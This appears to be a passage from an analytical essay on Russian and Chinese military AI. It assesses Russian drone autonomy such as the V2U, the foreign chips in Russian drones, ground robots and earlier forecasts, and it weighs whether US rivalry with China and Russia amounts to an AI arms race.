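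Bondar describes this as AI arriving step by step "at the tactical edge", meaning in the weapons and software of front-line units. Each step addresses a particular problem. For instance, jamming cut the link in the last seconds of an attack, so engineers automated that part of the attack. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but it adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. Similarly, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the Russian military has shifted effort from one comprehensive automated command system towards smaller programs for specific tasks.

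Firms that sell to both civilian and military customers have helped. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also makes drones that inspect pipelines and look for wildfires, using onboard software called IRRA to detect anything unusual. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar infers from the similar names that the two share the same software, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Bondar's broader argument, that civilian work gives such firms more data and more chances to test, doesn't depend on this inference. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion, relied instead on state contracts and promised AI-assisted control and swarms. Ukraine has repeatedly shot down Orions, and examination of the wreckage found little of the computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company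 was heading for bankruptcy.

Bondar's boldest finding is that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U. The physical evidence for this is good. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no external communications, so they could not have taken orders in flight. They could still have been flying to preloaded coordinates, which would be automation rather than autonomy, but the V2U also carries an Nvidia computer and, reportedly, a neural network trained to recognise objects.

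How well the V2U chooses targets is much less certain. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This is the most alarming incident in the study, but it happened before modems disappeared from the drones, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising markings on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference from images. Bendett said in an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen that early AI-enabled autonomy was in use but adapted poorly when conditions changed quickly.

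The electronics in Russian drones are mostly foreign. In a Ukrainian military intelligence database of captured equipment, Bondar identified 705 drone components that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. China matters more as the main channel through which restricted Western chips have reached Russia since 2022. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it is better evidence of Russia's dependence on foreign electronics than of how many of its drones use AI.

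Training has also changed in a way that addresses the fault Bendett found in the pre-war exercises. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combat drone unit whose instructors fight, then teach other units what worked. Ukrainian troops noticed Russian crews targeting their antennas and satellite terminals. This teaching doesn't reach everyone, and some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training before they go to the front.

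### How the forecasts fared

Bendett was right that Russia would turn to unmanned combat systems, but cheaper, mass-produced drones came to matter more than the machines on his list. Russia made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, according to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities Russia is building a drone empire* (2025), and its output of long-range drones then grew fivefold in less than a year. Attack drones smaller than the Orion were publicly known before the war, though it was hard to foresee how cheap they could become. Chatham House noted that in February 2021 the state conglomerate Rostec announced tests of the Lancet and the similar Kub in Syria.

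His forecast about autonomy has proved the most accurate. He expected partial results first, and the Molniya's guidance is one. The V2U may have arrived sooner than he thought likely, although it does only a narrow job autonomously and a mistake loses only a cheap drone. The large coordinated swarms that he said the ministry wanted have not appeared. Bondar found no confirmed use of Kronshtadt's swarm technology, even though Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat.

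On the ground, Anisimov's pessimism from 2018 still looks reasonable. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* reports that the Russian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers, not just assist them. So far, Russian ground robots carry only about 0.2% of the military's supplies, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. Unmanned vehicles handle roughly 90% of Ukrainian resupply on the Pokrovsk section of the front, although that is one hard-pressed sector and the Russian figure is an overall total.

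In December 2025 a Russian brigade claimed to have attacked using only robots, one blowing itself up and another firing grenades. Trench Art's *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades* (2025) quoted Bendett as saying that no footage was public. If the attack happened, the brigade used the first robot roughly as Anisimov had recommended, once, against an enemy position. Ukrainian robots have since captured a Russian position, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that most ground robots still run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb, jump or wade as infantry can.

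The export forecast was the least accurate, at least at first. In 2022 Russia had to buy Shahed attack drones from Iran, along with the expertise to build them. Russia now makes and modifies its own version, the Geran. According to reports from 2026, Iran has used Russian-made Gerans against the United Arab Emirates.

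## Whether the rivalry is an AI arms race

The Mad Scientist staff have described competition with China and Russia as a race. In August 2025, they wrote of an "ongoing race" to develop more lethal combat systems in their notes to The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War*, and warned that adversaries were "racing ahead" with plans for AI on the battlefield. Strictly speaking, an arms race is a contest in which each side builds weapons mainly because the other does. The label matters because people who think they are in a race have a reason to skimp on testing.

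### Who sets the pace

The Army uses the term "pacing threat" for the adversary against whose capabilities the US military measures its modernization. In early 2020 the blog applied it to both China and Russia. Post 213 was titled "China: Our Emergent Pacing Threat", and three posts later came "Russia: Our Current Pacing Threat". By December 2021, in the notes to the episode of The Convergence on how China fights, the staff called China the "lone pacing threat" and Russia a "near-peer". They cited the PLA's progress in weapons and concepts, and China's ability to compete through diplomacy, information and trade as well as force. Russia's poor showing in Ukraine cannot explain the demotion, because the invasion began eleven weeks after the notes appeared.

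The staff's language then grew more urgent. In the notes to The Convergence's *The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College Part 2*, they wrote that China was "feverishly modernizing". By 2025 they were also using the milder phrase "pacing challenge" to introduce the G-2's material on China.

A single pacing threat helps planners, who cannot design a brigade against every possible enemy, but it is a poor guide to military AI. Russia and Ukraine lead in cheap drones with onboard guidance because they use them daily, while most public evidence about China consists of articles, procurement notices and demonstrations.

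The G-2's official assessment, *The Operational Environment 2024-2034*, avoids this problem in at least one passage, which the podcast staff quoted in August 2025. The passage tells the Army to expect uncrewed systems "across the breadth and depth" of large-scale combat, without naming a particular enemy. By April 2026 the G-2 had built a numbered series around the assessment, with one volume on how Russia fights and two on China, including one on how its forces would fight a US brigade.

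### Authoritarian collusion

If China and Russia pooled their work on AI, the United States would have to keep ahead of their combined efforts. On 27 January 2026 the initiative and a centre at the College of William & Mary in Virginia held a one-day event, mainly online, on "authoritarian collusion". In William & Mary's announcement, *Mad Scientist Initiative*, the organisers assumed that authoritarian regimes "are working together to reshape today's strategic environment". They promised sessions on proxy wars and on the influence of Russia, China and Iran in the Global South and the polar regions, but did not mention AI.

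Howard Wang, a RAND political scientist, spoke on the panel about Ukraine, the Middle East and proxy wars. Ten weeks later, he said on The Convergence that PLA theorists had learned from Russia's operations in Crimea and Syria, were dismayed when the same approach failed in Ukraine, and then began taking lessons from American tactics there. This is closer to study than to collusion. Trade between China and Russia is better documented, including the Western chips that reach Russian drone makers through China, but neither the study nor the trade amounts to joint development of military AI.

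### The case for moving faster

The race argument has five steps, which the initiative's contributors and staff seldom set out together:

1. China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI. In a summary for its readers, Army Mad Scientist's *How China Fights blog post and podcast*, the staff credited China with having "completed extensive research and development" in the field.
2. AI speeds up decisions. Even Mark Bailey, the sceptical guest on the August 2025 podcast, called speed "the whole point" of using AI in military operations.
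3. The faster side wins. Armies call this advantage decision dominance, meaning the ability to understand a situation, decide and act before the enemy can. Ian Sullivan put the phrase in the title of post 364, "China and Russia: Achieving Decision Dominance and Information Advantage". The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia and China Look at the Future of War* also identifies decision dominance as the aim of China's military modernization.
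4. Rivals accept fewer ethical limits. The podcast staff wrote of an "asymmetry in ethics".
5. The United States must therefore move faster.

Sullivan, who headed the TRADOC G-2 by early 2024, made a more careful case in *Three Dates, Three Windows, and All of DOTMLPF-P* (2024), published in the Army journal *Military Review*. The acronym covers everything the Army can change about itself, from doctrine and training to facilities. The article starts from three Chinese target dates. According to the CIA's director at the time, Xi wants the PLA ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 but has not necessarily decided to do it. The PLA is supposed to be intelligentized by 2035 and a world-class military by 2049.

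Sullivan thought the years from 2025 to 2030 might be the most dangerous, because the PLA would have finished much of its modernization before the US Army completed its own, due in 2030. He expected a long struggle after that to harness new technology, especially AI, which he said China increasingly saw as "the true focus" of competition between great powers. In support, he quoted a passage from a 2019 Chinese government defence white paper that describes a trend towards weapons that are long-range, precise, intelligent, stealthy or unmanned, but does not single out AI.

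He did not expect machines to decide the rivalry, either. He wrote that looking only at China's new equipment would miss the point of its reforms, and he thought people would be the US military's critical advantage until 2030. Chinese officers have little varied experience and no recent combat, corruption is endemic, and the PLA has struggled to develop good sergeants, though he added that an army relying on long-range missiles may need them less. The US and Chinese militaries are racing to modernize, each on its own schedule, and AI is only one part of each effort.

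### How much investment, and in what

China is clearly putting money into military AI, but it is less certain that China and the United States are trying to outspend each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI makes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the United States has better talent and chips but a bureaucracy that is slow to use them.

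One per cent of more than $800 billion is still over $8 billion, and the figure does not measure Chinese spending. Even so, Scharre's point about adoption is the best single correction I have found to the idea of an AI arms race.

 If slow adoption is the main obstacle, the Army gains more by fixing how it buys and tests software than by starting new programmes.

The competitors also use some of the same technology. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, has been a preferred base for Chinese military and security tools. A better open model from an American company can therefore speed up development on both sides.

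In 2019 the blog published an early objection to the excitement about AI, post 134, by Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer, researchers at the Pardee Center. The center's *On Hype and Hyperwar* summarises the post as a plea to replace futurism inspired by science fiction with studies grounded in data. "Hyperwar" means fighting at machine speed with very little human decision-making. Meisel and Moyer directed readers to slower changes, such as shifts in population and economic weight.

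Meisel and Moyer questioned how much attention AI deserved, which does not refute most of the arms race argument. AI has since advanced very quickly, but their advice on method still holds. In Ukraine, AI was used mostly for small fixes to cheap drones, and a reader who had absorbed many stories about hyperwar would have been looking for something else.

### Whether the faster side wins

Bailey chairs a department at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, and he serves in the Army Reserve. He worried that militaries buy equipment assuming it will behave the same way in the same conditions, while modern AI may not.

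Bailey compared a neural network with a straight line fitted to data. The line's slope is easy to interpret, but a network may have billions of parameters, and nobody can say what most of them contribute to an answer. If engineers cannot explain how a system works, they will struggle to make sure it does what commanders want, and commanders will struggle to control it. Bailey suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as sorting data for analysts who check the results. The usual readiness scale assumes steady progress from laboratory to battlefield, but one of his students had designed a scale for AI on which a system can move backwards when its surroundings change.

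A military can also gain a speed advantage by slowing its enemy down, which may be easier than speeding up. Wang said that PLA writers regularly list breaking an opponent's command system among the aims of cognitive operations, although he had seen little published on how they would do it. He imagined a deepfake of a senior American officer giving orders. The fake would succeed if it made staff doubt real orders, even if nobody obeyed it. Faster planning software would not help a headquarters whose staff doubted its orders.

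CNAS (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the American side. It judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to regain the lopsided information advantage it had over Iraq in the Gulf War, and recommended seeking "degradation dominance", which means coping better than the enemy when everyone's networks are failing. The recommendation rests partly on the belief that China and Russia would cope badly with chaos because their command is centralised. Russia's invasion of Ukraine at first supported that belief, but Russian drone crews and workshops later improvised well, which shows that an army with rigid central command can still adapt at the front.

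### Whether rivals have fewer scruples

As evidence of the "asymmetry in ethics", the podcast staff noted that some PLA thinkers hope AI will let China leap past the United States, and that Vladimir Putin once said whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". These points are evidence of ambition, but they don't address what Chinese or Russian commanders would refuse to do.

American limits are also looser than the phrase suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but as the staff point out in their own notes, US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Most of the Chinese writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed expected people to stay in command. The best evidence for an asymmetry is Russia's V2U drone, which appears to be free to pick its own targets.

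When the hosts asked Bailey whether different moral standards gave the PLA an advantage, he said that Americans and people in other countries may each overlook risks that the other sees. He opposes letting any country's machines decide who dies. But he accepts some automation, such as a gun that fires at anything inside a zone a commander has marked out, because the commander has made the decision.

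### Preparing without racing

Critics of the race argument disagree among themselves. Kania, whose research the initiative often uses, objected to the label in a 2018 Defense One article, "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race", arguing that AI is a family of techniques with many uses and not a weapon in itself. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, has argued that an AI arms race between the United States and China would have no winners, which is a reason to avoid one but doesn't show that it isn't happening.

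Bailey is closer to Triolo. He thinks competition gives governments a "perverse incentive" to put AI into dangerous systems, and he would like a treaty modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons, but he is pessimistic about getting one. Inspectors can look for uranium, but anyone with enough money can rent computers and train a model, so he suggests that controls might have to focus on advanced chips and large data centres. Scharre rejects the "arms race" label, but he also fears that competition could push militaries to hand over control of drones that people now fly remotely.

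An Army officer can accept all of this and still want to prepare for a capable enemy. Much of what Sullivan recommended in 2024, such as harder training, more exercises in the Pacific, and better education about China, would be worth doing even if Chinese AI fell short of its developers' expectations. Wang gave similar advice, calling for more industrial capacity among allies, backup communications, and procedures for isolating false messages before they spread through a headquarters.

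An army can also counter a weapon without having the same one. A brigade facing drones that jamming doesn't affect needs ways to hide from them and shoot them down, whether or not it has similar drones. The case for matching an opponent's speed is strongest where machines fight machines. If a large swarm arrives faster than people can assign guns to targets, the defender needs automation too.

### Whether the talk of a race feeds itself

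Each side cites the other as a reason for its own programmes. The podcast staff quoted a briefing for the US Congress in which some senior defence leaders say the country "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. According to the Hoover Institution's essay, American plans for autonomous weapons intensified China's efforts.

Wang's account of Starlink, the American satellite internet network, gives an extreme example of such fears. Starlink is not an AI weapon, but some leading PLA researchers have described it as the fulfilment of Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan for missile defence from space. Several Chinese authors cite a 2020 PLA simulation in which Starlink satellites intercepted 350 intercontinental missiles without missing one. Wang doubted that Starlink could do this, and attributed the claims to Xi's order that the PLA think in terms of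 worst cases. China has tested one of the proposed countermeasures, anti-satellite lasers, and its researchers have discussed microwave weapons and a rival constellation that might crowd Starlink's orbits.

The intern who co-hosted the episode joked in response that perhaps the United States should invest in some of the capabilities China thinks it has. A planner could make the same suggestion seriously.

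Political forecasts can reinforce each other in the same way. Wang said Chinese officials expect the United States to become more willing to use force as China catches up. Sullivan cited General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, as saying that some Chinese leaders may have concluded war with the United States is inevitable. Wang cautioned that the PLA's alarming assessments are only one of many influences on Xi.

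The Mad Scientist Initiative probably plays a small part in any such cycle. The PLA writings that Wang described were reactions to American satellites and operations, not to an Army blog. There is little evidence that the initiative has changed Army decisions about Chinese or Russian AI. The most specific public claim, that the 2017 conferences helped shape the Army's robotics strategy, comes from the Army itself. Sullivan's influence is easier to see, but he both wrote for the initiative's blog and ran the intelligence staff it belongs to, so an idea that appears in both places may have started in either.
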